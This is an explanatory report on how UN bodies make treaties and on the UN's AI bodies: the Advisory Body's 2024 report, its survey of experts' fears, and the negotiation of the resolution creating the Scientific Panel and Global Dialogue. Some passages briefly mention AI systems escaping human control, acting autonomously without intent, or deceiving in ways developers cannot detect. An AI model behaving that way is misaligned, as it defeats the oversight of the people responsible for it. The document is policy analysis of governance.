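# United Nations Bodies and the Making of an International AI Agreement

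## What it takes to start and draft a treaty at the United Nations

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of states that began in 1945 with 51 members and now has 193, nearly every country in the world. Governments use it to negotiate treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them. Since 2023 the UN has set up an advisory group, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments on artificial intelligence (AI), and its telecommunications agency has expanded its own AI work. By early December 2026 governments had not authorised any UN body to negotiate a general treaty on AI. Whether the existing bodies could bring one about depends largely on the UN's ordinary procedures for making treaties, most of which are decades older than AI policy.

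### From agenda to ratification

A treaty usually starts as an item on the agenda of the General Assembly, the UN organ in which each member state has one vote. Member states, the Secretary-General (who heads the UN's staff) and other principal organs, such as the Security Council, can propose new items. The proposer submits a letter with an explanatory memorandum, according to the General Assembly handbook of the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, and the General Committee, a steering group, recommends whether to accept, reject or postpone the item. A place on the agenda lets delegates debate a problem but doesn't commit any government to a treaty.

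Before treaty talks can begin, states must adopt a negotiating mandate, which sets the talks' scope, forum and deadline. In the General Assembly, the mandate is a resolution. The member state that writes the draft is called the sponsor, and UN staff may help if asked. Only a member state or the Assembly's president can table a draft, that is, formally submit it for decision. *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, a UN press account from December 2025, reports a recent decision to hold a conference in Manila to "elaborate and conclude" a binding instrument on protecting people in disasters. The conference will run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The Assembly also set a week in the late summer of 2026 for a preparatory committee.

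States in such talks often meet as a committee. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025), an Assembly committee elects a chair, one or more vice-chairs and a rapporteur, considering both geographical balance and experience. The chair calls on delegates to speak, rules on points of order and has "complete control of the proceedings", but remains under the committee's authority. Members can appeal a ruling and overturn it by majority vote.

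The chair usually prepares a first draft for delegates to work from, with help from the secretariat, the UN staff who serve the talks. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) covers both the "initial negotiating text" and the "chair's text" of environmental talks. Such a draft has no legal standing, but it is influential because a delegation that dislikes a paragraph has to persuade the others to remove it.

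From then on the states draft the text jointly, which is slow. After each round somebody circulates a compilation text, which uses square brackets to show which delegation wants each proposed change. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs illustrates the practice with an invented resolution in praise of chocolate, in which the European Union and the G-77, a bloc of developing countries, both want to delete the word "Swiss". Delegates mark a paragraph "agreed ad referendum" when they accept it in principle but still need confirmation from their capitals. If they cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", phrases that the Assembly has adopted before. A draft resolution may then go into a silence procedure, under which it counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

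If the talks succeed, they end with adoption, which settles the treaty's wording. The textbook chapter *Adoption and authentication* treats this as the first decisive stage in concluding a treaty. By default, under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a text needs the consent of all the states that took part in drawing it up, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it. The same majority may choose a different rule, so a conference can commit itself to consensus before it discusses any substance. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty text itself. It did so in December 2025 with a convention on negotiable cargo documents, and authorised a signing ceremony in Accra for the second half of 2026.

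Adopting a treaty does not bind any government, even one that negotiated the text and voted for it. Each government decides separately whether to join, usually by signing the treaty and then ratifying it after approval at home. According to DIRCO's *Terminology relating to treaties*, a glossary from South Africa's foreign ministry, a state that did not sign can accede instead, with the same legal effect. For human rights treaties, the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) describes how a state accedes. The competent national body, which may be a parliament, a head of state or some combination, makes a formal decision, and the government sends a signed instrument to the Secretary-General in New York.

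### What a resolution can and cannot do

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. These recommendations are not binding, but the Assembly can make binding decisions on the UN's internal matters. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists these as the regular budget, elections to UN councils, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Assembly voted overwhelmingly for strong action on climate change after the United States had lobbied against the measure, but that the resolution was non-binding.

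Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it needs, and the Assembly has used this power to set up peace operations and commissions of inquiry. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, points to a ruling of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, that the Assembly's powers go beyond discussion and recommendation and can have "dispositive force and effect". In AI policy, the Assembly can create an expert panel, appoint its members, fund its work, call a conference, open treaty talks and adopt the resulting text, but it cannot order a company to stop training a model or a government to license one.

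The Security Council is the organ that can issue orders to all member states, under Article 25. Its non-procedural decisions need nine of fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are American or Chinese. Either government could veto a binding Council decision about these companies.

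### Majorities and consensus

Article 18 sets two thresholds for Assembly votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, budgetary questions and the admission of new members, need two-thirds. The Assembly can add categories of important questions by simple majority. A resolution on AI and development would ordinarily need a simple majority, while a recommendation about AI as a danger to international peace would need two-thirds.

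Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution needs fewer votes in favour when members abstain. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on trade with 131 states in favour, 3 against and 47 abstaining. If the two-thirds rule had applied, 90 of the 134 votes cast would have been enough, which is fewer than half of the UN's members. On the same day, delegates voted 76 to 75 to postpone action on a text about disability rights.

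Most delegations still prefer consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote because no state formally objects. Consensus differs from unanimity because a government may dislike parts of a text but let it pass and explain its reservations afterwards. Any member can end the consensus by requesting a vote, even if the other 192 are content. Any member can also insist on a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's position.

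*How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run mock UN conferences, argues for consensus on the grounds that resolutions are not binding and governments that did not vote for one are less likely to carry it out. It adds that wording from a consensus resolution has more weight in later negotiations than wording that passed on a vote. Consensus matters even more for a treaty, because an outvoted state can decline to ratify it.

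The drawback of consensus is that one determined government can hold out until the others weaken the text. The others then have to judge whether a strong treaty without that government is worth more than a weak one with it. For AI, the answer depends a great deal on which government is objecting. Losing a country with no frontier AI company may be tolerable, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States or China would leave out many of the companies it was meant to cover.

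Consensus has also become less common in the General Assembly. The UN guide puts the share of resolutions adopted by consensus at roughly 80 per cent, and a report on voting patterns hosted by the Jewish Virtual Library puts it at about 72 per cent. But in December 2025 the Assembly held recorded votes on all 41 resolutions from its economic committee. One, on information technology for development, passed by 181 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against. The American delegate said Washington had negotiated "only where we saw opportunities to advance US priorities". The Danish delegate, speaking for the European Union, regretted that delegations had called votes on almost all the resolutions that had previously passed by consensus. News Arena India, relaying a Japanese broadcaster's count, reported 187 votes among the more than 300 resolutions of 2025, with the United States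 opposed in 170 of them. Gaston notes that in July 2026 the Assembly's review of its counter-terrorism strategy failed to win consensus for the first time since 2006.

Legal texts have so far avoided contested votes. The cargo convention and the Manila conference both came through the Assembly's legal committee, whose 14 resolutions and 4 decisions all passed without a vote on a day when votes elsewhere were contested. An AI treaty would not necessarily avoid a contested vote, because the Assembly decides case by case which committee takes a new item.

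### Five jobs, and who can do them

A driver is a body that moves states towards an agreement by setting the agenda, supplying evidence, convening states, drafting the text or adopting it. The Charter, the rules of procedure and UN practice divide these five jobs unevenly among UN bodies.

| Body | Setting the agenda | Supplying evidence | Convening | Drafting | Adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
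| Secretary-General | Can propose an Assembly item and alert the Security Council to threats to peace | Writes the reports that the Assembly requests | Can suggest an Assembly meeting but not call one | Staff help when states ask | No |
| Expert panel | Only through the attention its findings attract | Yes, its main task | No | Only if its mandate includes drafting | No |
| Specialised agency | Within its own field | Yes, on technical matters | Can call its own members together | Yes, for its own treaties and standards | Yes, through its member states |
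| Committee of states | Cannot add new items by itself | Can hear experts | Meets as its mandate allows | Yes | Approves a text and passes it on |
| General Assembly | Yes | Can initiate studies | Yes, including treaty conferences | Through its members and committees | Yes |

The Secretary-General has an unusual mix of independence and limited power. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids him to take instructions from any government, and the General Assembly's rules let him address it at any time on any question before it. He also regularly supplies the Assembly with evidence, because it makes an average of 250 requests for his reports each session. But he has no vote, cannot submit a resolution and depends on states to take up his proposals.

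Experts normally provide evidence and leave the drafting of treaties to governments. An important exception is the International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the General Assembly. It prepares draft articles that governments may later turn into a treaty, and it does so because states have asked it to. A scientific panel without such a request can describe a danger in detail but has no say over the remedy.

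The General Assembly has limited authority over the UN's specialised agencies. Under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, governments create each agency by a separate agreement, and a second agreement links it to the UN. Each agency has its own members and governing meetings. The Assembly may examine an agency's administrative budget and make recommendations to it, but cannot direct it to negotiate a treaty. A treaty could also start in the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 elected states, which under Article 62 may prepare draft conventions for the Assembly and call international conferences.

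### The UN's AI bodies and three tests

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was a group of experts who advised the Secretary-General and published their final report in September 2024. That month, member states agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 under resolution 79/325. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a UN meeting of governments and other parties, first held in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's specialised agency for digital technologies, with 194 member states and its own treaties.

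Three questions help to judge how well each UN body could drive an agreement: whose consent it carries, how fast it works, and how much its members know about frontier AI. Consent matters because an expert finding commits only the experts who signed it, unlike a text that governments have accepted. Speed matters because UN procedure takes years and frontier AI changes within months. The Manila conference opens more than a year after the Assembly's decision, and ratification comes later still. Knowledge is scarce because a few companies build the most advanced systems and hold much of the information about how those systems behave. A UN body has to obtain that information from the companies, from governments that test the models, or from outside researchers, who often see less than either.

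## The 2024 report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. He had first proposed such a group in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, he gave two reasons for acting: AI already carried immediate and long-term risks, and a small group of countries and companies seemed to hold most of the power over it.

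The UN Secretary-General chose the members from government nominations and a public call for candidates. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports that 39 people from 33 countries were selected from more than 2,000 nominations for 12-month terms. They served in a personal capacity, so none represented a government or an employer. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a minister from the United Arab Emirates, a member of the Saudi parliament and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university. Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) highlighted the company executives, including Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.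 Donors, not the regular UN budget, paid for a small secretariat.

### The interim and final reports

The members published an interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the launch, and took comments until the end of March 2024. The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) set out seven functions that international governance would have to perform, but declined to choose an institution. It ordered the functions by "hardness", from assessing the science to enforcing binding rules, and divided them into 15 tasks with a rough time for setting up each. Scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up, the negotiation of norms, including treaties, 24 to 36 months, and enforcement, verification and emergency response 36 months. Counting from publication, treaty work would have been in place by the end of 2026 at the latest.

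The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, after 18 expert sessions on particular subjects and more than 250 written submissions. The report kept the interim report's five guiding principles, one of which is that the UN Charter and human rights law should anchor AI governance. But it dropped the interim report's timetable and replaced the functions proposed there with seven recommended mechanisms, none of which would by itself bind a government or a company. The members called the text a "majority consensus", meaning that they broadly agreed with it and no member had to endorse every point.

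### The case for the UN, and the 118 missing states

Companies build AI systems from data, chips and minerals that come from all over the world and sell them across borders, but national regulations apply only within each country. The Advisory Body concluded that no country could govern the resulting harms alone, and that the leading companies often had more influence over how people use AI than most governments did. It conceded that the UN was "far from perfect" but thought that the organization's universal membership and basis in international law gave it a legitimacy that smaller groups lacked.

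The UN's own work on AI was scattered among agencies that each worked within their field, and none covered AI as a whole. The members counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, such as human rights and trade treaties, and 23 of them were binding. Another 29 documents dealt with AI specifically, but none was binding.

The report's best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. The advisory body looked at seven initiatives that cross regions: the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (2019); the G20's AI principles (2019); the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024); a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022); a statement by G7 ministers (2023); and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). A state counted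 as having joined if it had endorsed the relevant document or, for the convention, taken part in the drafting. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count. Seven states had joined all seven initiatives. The 118 that had joined none were 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. Every state in the Western European and Others Group, a UN grouping that includes the United States, had joined at least one.

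The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so the seven countries with a full score are the G7. Most states could not have joined the G20 principles either. The sample also leaves out regional schemes and the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The count is therefore good evidence that poorer countries were missing from the groups that shaped early AI policy, but weaker evidence that they had made no commitments on AI. It also gives every state equal weight, although a few absences matter far more than the rest for frontier AI. China, for instance, endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later.

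### What the surveyed experts feared

The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey of experts, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The survey ran from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 people in 68 countries responded. The office invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body's members, then used referrals to reach regions with few respondents. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group. Americans made up 21 per cent of all respondents and Chinese nationals 4 per cent.

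The office asked whether technical change and the adoption of AI would be faster over the next 18 months than in the previous three months. Some 74 per cent expected faster technical change and 89 per cent faster adoption. It also asked how concerned people were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the same 18 months, and 71 per cent chose "concerned" or "very concerned" on a five-point scale. Respondents rated 14 particular harms on the same scale, and the answers for eight of them were as follows.

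| Harm over the next 18 months | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality arising from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
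| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Respondents from outside the Western group worried more about unintended autonomous actions, averaging 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 in the Western group. People who trained or developed AI worried slightly less than others about most harms. The office recruited through its own networks, so the percentages apply to those networks and not to AI experts in general. The time limit matters even more, because a respondent who expected AI systems to escape human control in 2030 could truthfully answer "not concerned". The low ranking of that danger is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

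### The seven recommendations and their fate

Governments have clearly carried out the first two recommendations. The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines. These experts would volunteer their time and control their own findings, and UN staff would support them. They would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on AI and development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. The General Assembly created such a panel in August 2025. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls it the "direct product" of the recommendation.

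The advisory body probably influenced the Global Digital Compact more through its interim report and its members' briefings than through its final report. Heads of state adopted the Compact, which promised a panel and a dialogue, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, so diplomats must have negotiated those promises earlier. The interim report had already proposed regular expert assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the members had been briefing governments since January.

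The report's second recommendation was a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year alongside existing UN events. Governments, companies and civil society groups would compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed national authorities. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in the same resolution as the Panel, but made it a yearly meeting.

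The third was an AI standards exchange. Standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024 but had not agreed on definitions of common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and look for gaps. ITU and the other main standards bodies could jointly lead a first summit. In the Compact, governments only called on standards bodies to work together. ITU and partner organisations have since opened a shared database of AI standards, which provides part of what the register would offer.

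Two recommendations dealt with capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. A network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, would offer training, data and time on shared computers. A global fund would pay for much of this, under an independent board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated goods and services. That was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, but large by UN standards. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports its development goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023, and companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017. In the Compact, governments promised partnerships on training and access to computing power but did not create the network, and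 they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing instead of setting up the fund.

The sixth recommendation was a global framework for AI training data. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start a process to agree on definitions, common standards on where data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The members said the result need not be binding law and would create no new data rights. In the Compact, governments assigned data governance in general to a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, but did not adopt the specific plan for AI training data.

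The last proposal was an AI office in the UN Secretariat, which would report to the Secretary-General, serve the panel and the dialogue, and act as the "glue" between UN agencies. The Secretariat now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI and has taken on at least some of the intended work. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits this office, ITU and UNESCO with reviewing more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel.

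### Why the members proposed neither an agency nor a treaty

Guterres's terms of reference allowed the final report to include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The Advisory Body considered such an agency but decided against it for the time being. It had learned in its consultations that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

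There was also a legal reason. Feedback on the interim report had persuaded the members that states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could verify or enforce them. Yet the members did not ask governments to start negotiating a general AI treaty. They called for a treaty only on autonomous weapons, urging states to follow up on the Secretary-General's call to conclude one by 2026.

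The advisory body's members also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps states with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept inspections to show that they are not making weapons. Nuclear technology involves specific materials that are hard to hide, and governments control much of the equipment. AI, by contrast, is spread across private industry, and the same system can serve many purposes. One alternative that interested the advisory body's members was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty. Its members review each other, and falling short damages a country's reputation.

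The members named conditions for reconsidering whether to create an agency. These were the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the systems of 2024. If governments then created an agency, it could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify compliance. The members suggested that the scientific panel commission research on when an agency would be necessary, and left the decision to states.

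These conditions are hard to use because the members attached no measurements to them and gave nobody the job of declaring when one was met. They also warned that "waiting for a threat to emerge" might make any response too late.

### Objections and replies

Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google helped write advice on how the world should govern their industry. Serving in a personal capacity did not remove their interest in the outcome. In the Advisory Body's defence, its members also included officials, academics and campaigners, and people from the companies bring knowledge that the UN otherwise lacks. The members also wrote that AI could not be left to "the whims of markets alone" and criticised the concentration of power in a few firms. Yet none of the seven recommendations would force a company to disclose anything. Governments' reluctance would explain this just as well as company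 influence would.

A second complaint is that the final report has no means of enforcement. Some of the organisations the members consulted had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital (GPD), a digital rights organisation that had supported the members during their work, calls the result more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention the interim report had promised. GPD mainly objects that the members stopped asking which functions the world needs and instead tried to fill gaps between existing initiatives. It would have put risk monitoring and common standards ahead of wider access to AI. It also feared that a central office in New York would give campaigners and other outsiders fewer ways to take part than the existing spread of UN forums.

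The members answered that enforcement needs a treaty and that governments did not want a costly agency. This fairly describes the politics of 2024, but it does not explain why the treaty timetable disappeared, since the members could have kept it as a proposal for governments to accept or reject.

The network, the fund and the data framework mainly concern access to AI, and the members mentioned the possibility of human extinction only in passing. They said they had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks because they did not know which long-term future was more likely. Their emphasis can also be defended on political grounds. Most UN members do not build frontier AI, and many would see little reason to support a regime that offered them only restrictions. The report's members hoped that joint work on capacity-building would create "habits of cooperation". But the fund has no equivalent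 of the IAEA's inspections. Countries would receive help without accepting limits in return, and the countries that most need help are not the ones building the most dangerous systems. The fund could win votes for an AI agreement, but it would do little to make the United States or China accept one.

### How far the Advisory Body was a driver

The Advisory Body contributed most to setting the agenda, one of the five jobs of a driver. Governments quickly took up its ideas for the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and were not binding.

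The report supplied limited evidence. Its count of missing states became a strong argument for inclusion, and its survey recorded experts' fears in May 2024. But the body's members did not test AI systems or examine companies' internal records. On frontier AI, they relied on published work, consultations and knowledge from their own jobs.

The members held more than 40 consultations with experts, companies and officials across all regions, but governments did not negotiate or give up positions in them. The members drafted recommendations, some detailed enough to serve as a first sketch of the Panel's mandate, but they wrote no treaty text and had no power to adopt what they recommended.

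The Advisory Body delivered its final report in under 11 months. This was fast by UN standards, partly because its members did not answer to governments and could publish without unanimity. Governments still had to negotiate the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, which took until August 2025, almost as long as the Advisory Body's entire work.

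## How the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue but left most of the details open, including how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, what the Dialogue would produce and who would pay. In November, the General Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked ambassadors Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to facilitate the talks, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They chaired the meetings and wrote the drafts.

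The official calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings with member states between 17 January and 11 June 2025, and two with companies, campaigners and other outsiders. The facilitators published an outline in February, a first full text (the "zero draft") in March and four revisions by mid-July.

### From two committees to a single list

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) outlined an ambitious panel. Its experts would anticipate developments, give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies and start their own research on gaps in countries' capacity. They would publish at least one assessment a year, and shorter briefs when they saw a need.

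In the zero draft of 19 March, the facilitators proposed splitting the Panel into two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, the Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member Expert Committee to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member Advisory Committee to contribute to it. The experts were to assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", look for biases in models and keep up with "rapid advancements in the field", according to a passage of the draft that the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, reproduced in its comments (ICC, 2025).

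Civil society groups disliked the two committees and complained in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that the relationship between the committees was unclear. They also wanted safeguards against capture by companies and dominance by states, and asked that members disclose their interests throughout their terms as well as at nomination.

The first revision, of 15 May, merged the committees into one panel of 40 members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose them. The Secretary-General would appoint half of this committee, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect the other half from candidates nominated by governments. The Plenary would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that met twice a year, discussed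 the Panel's work and decided when and where to hold the next Dialogue. No other proposal in the talks came as close to a standing intergovernmental body on AI, and governments that wanted a treaty could later have asked the Assembly to let the Plenary negotiate one.

That arrangement lasted less than three weeks. In the second revision, of 4 June, the facilitators removed both the Plenary and the Appointment Committee. Under this version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, and the Assembly would appoint them. The first revision had already dropped the word "capabilities", and the second dropped "timely". Losing "capabilities" matters less than it may seem, because nobody can assess the risks of an AI system without asking what it can do. But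 the experts had also lost the explicit job of giving early warnings, and would now only synthesise and analyse existing research. They would have no mandate to run their own tests and no power to demand information from companies.

The facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), hoped to finish quickly and told delegations in a letter of 4 June that they intended to start a silence procedure soon after the next meeting. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a comment published by Global Partners Digital on 17 June, reported that the G-77 and China had said they could not support the draft. They wanted arrangements that put help for developing countries first and gave governments the leading role. Global Partners Digital, by contrast, thought that the second revision gave states too much control over appointments and outsiders too small a part in the Dialogue.

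The G-77 got much of what it had asked for. The third revision, which the United Nations published on 24 June, expanded the words "capacity gaps" into a clause on computing power, skills and access to AI applications in developing countries. It also added a paragraph on how UN agencies should use the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to help those countries, and a clause on open-source software and open AI models. Given the timing, the G-77's refusal probably produced the clauses on capacity-building. The same draft required candidates to disclose their interests, which earlier text had only encouraged. This was close to what the civil society groups had asked for in April, though other delegations may have wanted it as well.

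On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out a fourth revision under silence procedure, giving governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one probably did, because the text changed again. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, came with a fifth revision dated 1 August.

Some late changes concerned who could sit on the Panel. The third revision allowed at most two members of the same nationality. The fourth replaced this with a limit of two from the same institution and dropped an earlier promise to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), includes both limits and restores the promise about government nominees. "Participation in nomination processes"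 was one of the G-77's stated priorities. Earlier drafts had also promised due consideration to "other nominations", but the final resolution does not.

### What the Dialogue would lead to

In every revision, the facilitators rewrote the provision on what governments would do with the Dialogue's discussions. It became paragraph 8 of the resolution.

| Text | Date in 2025 | Result of the Dialogue |
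|---|---|---|
| Outline | 28 February | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft | 19 March | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision | 15 May | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision | 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision | 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review |
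| Fourth revision | 17 July | A declaration negotiated by governments, which companies and others could endorse |
| Final resolution | 26 August | "Common understandings" reached in consultations among governments |

CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the resolution proposed in the third revision was contentious, and calls the final rewording of paragraph 8 the most significant change from the fourth revision. It does not name the delegations that objected. The G-77 was on the other side, having asked for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Opponents of regulation were not alone in resisting a text negotiated by governments. Global Partners Digital had urged delegates to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes" because it feared that campaigners and researchers would lose their say.

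Under the final wording of paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The results will feed into the Compact's review and into "further discussions". The paragraph has some features of a negotiating mandate, since it specifies who will lead the talks and implies a deadline, but it lacks the main one, a decision to write a binding text. The Assembly does not have to adopt the common understandings. But governments have committed themselves to look for agreed priorities, and a state that wants a treaty could use those priorities as the scope of a proposed mandate.

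### Other clauses that bear on a treaty

Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies. The exclusion became broader over successive drafts. In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Compact. In the third, it applied to the resolution itself, and from the fourth onwards it also applied to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The facilitators did not attribute the wording to any delegation.

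Global Partners Digital warned that the exclusion could put many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, outside the remit of the two bodies. But the wording excludes only "artificial intelligence for military purposes", so the Panel can presumably study a general-purpose model that an army also uses, as long as it leaves out the military use. The clause is also in the preamble, where the Assembly sets out background and takes no decisions, and it does not stop the Assembly from giving another body a wider mandate. The exclusion is still a considerable limitation in practice, since the use of AI in armed conflict was among the most common worries in the Advisory Body's survey, and talks about civilian AI will do little to reassure a government that mainly fears a rival's armed forces.

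The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase that first appeared in the second revision. Its experts may describe a danger and what research has found about ways to reduce it, but may not tell governments which to choose. They could report, for instance, that developers have no dependable way to detect deception in their models, but could not recommend that governments license those models or open treaty talks. This gives governments that dislike regulation less reason to attack the report. But someone else must turn the findings into proposals, and the resolution does not assign that job to anyone. The Dialogue's co-chairs come closest to having it, since they choose its main topics and write a summary of each meeting.

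Governments also kept the Dialogue short. It meets once a year for "up to two days", alternating between Geneva and New York, and always alongside another UN event. A normal UN working day has two three-hour meetings, so two days allow twelve hours. If every member state spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take sixteen hours. The two days must also cover the Panel's report, discussions by theme, and contributions from companies and campaigners. Delegates to the Manila conference, by comparison, will have at least three weeks to finish a single treaty. Governments can use the Dialogue to state positions and find allies, but they would have to do any drafting elsewhere.

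Neither body has its own budget. The facilitators' zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat that drew on the UN's digital technology office, ITU and UNESCO. The final text asks him only to "facilitate" support "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. Governments, companies, foundations and other donors may contribute voluntarily, but their contributions must be made public. This arrangement spares delegates a fight over new money, but even with disclosure, the Panel may depend on gifts from the richest governments, or from companies whose products its members assess.

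Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference during the Compact's review, in the session that opens in September 2027. The second revision had required a review. The G-77, which wanted the bodies to last, could accept the weaker wording because it sets no date for closing them. Critics can still use the review to shrink or end the bodies, and supporters can use it to ask for more, drawing on the common understandings they will have by then.

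### Adoption in August 2025

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the Assembly's record. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G-77, said the group had been flexible over eight months of talks but had not given up its core priorities. The first of these was "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" (Group of 77, 2025). Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus showed that the UN remained relevant.

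The United States let the AI resolution pass without requesting a vote. At the same meeting, it requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press account of the day, reports an American speech on that text but none on AI. Such accounts are summaries, so this one may have left out an American reservation about the AI resolution.

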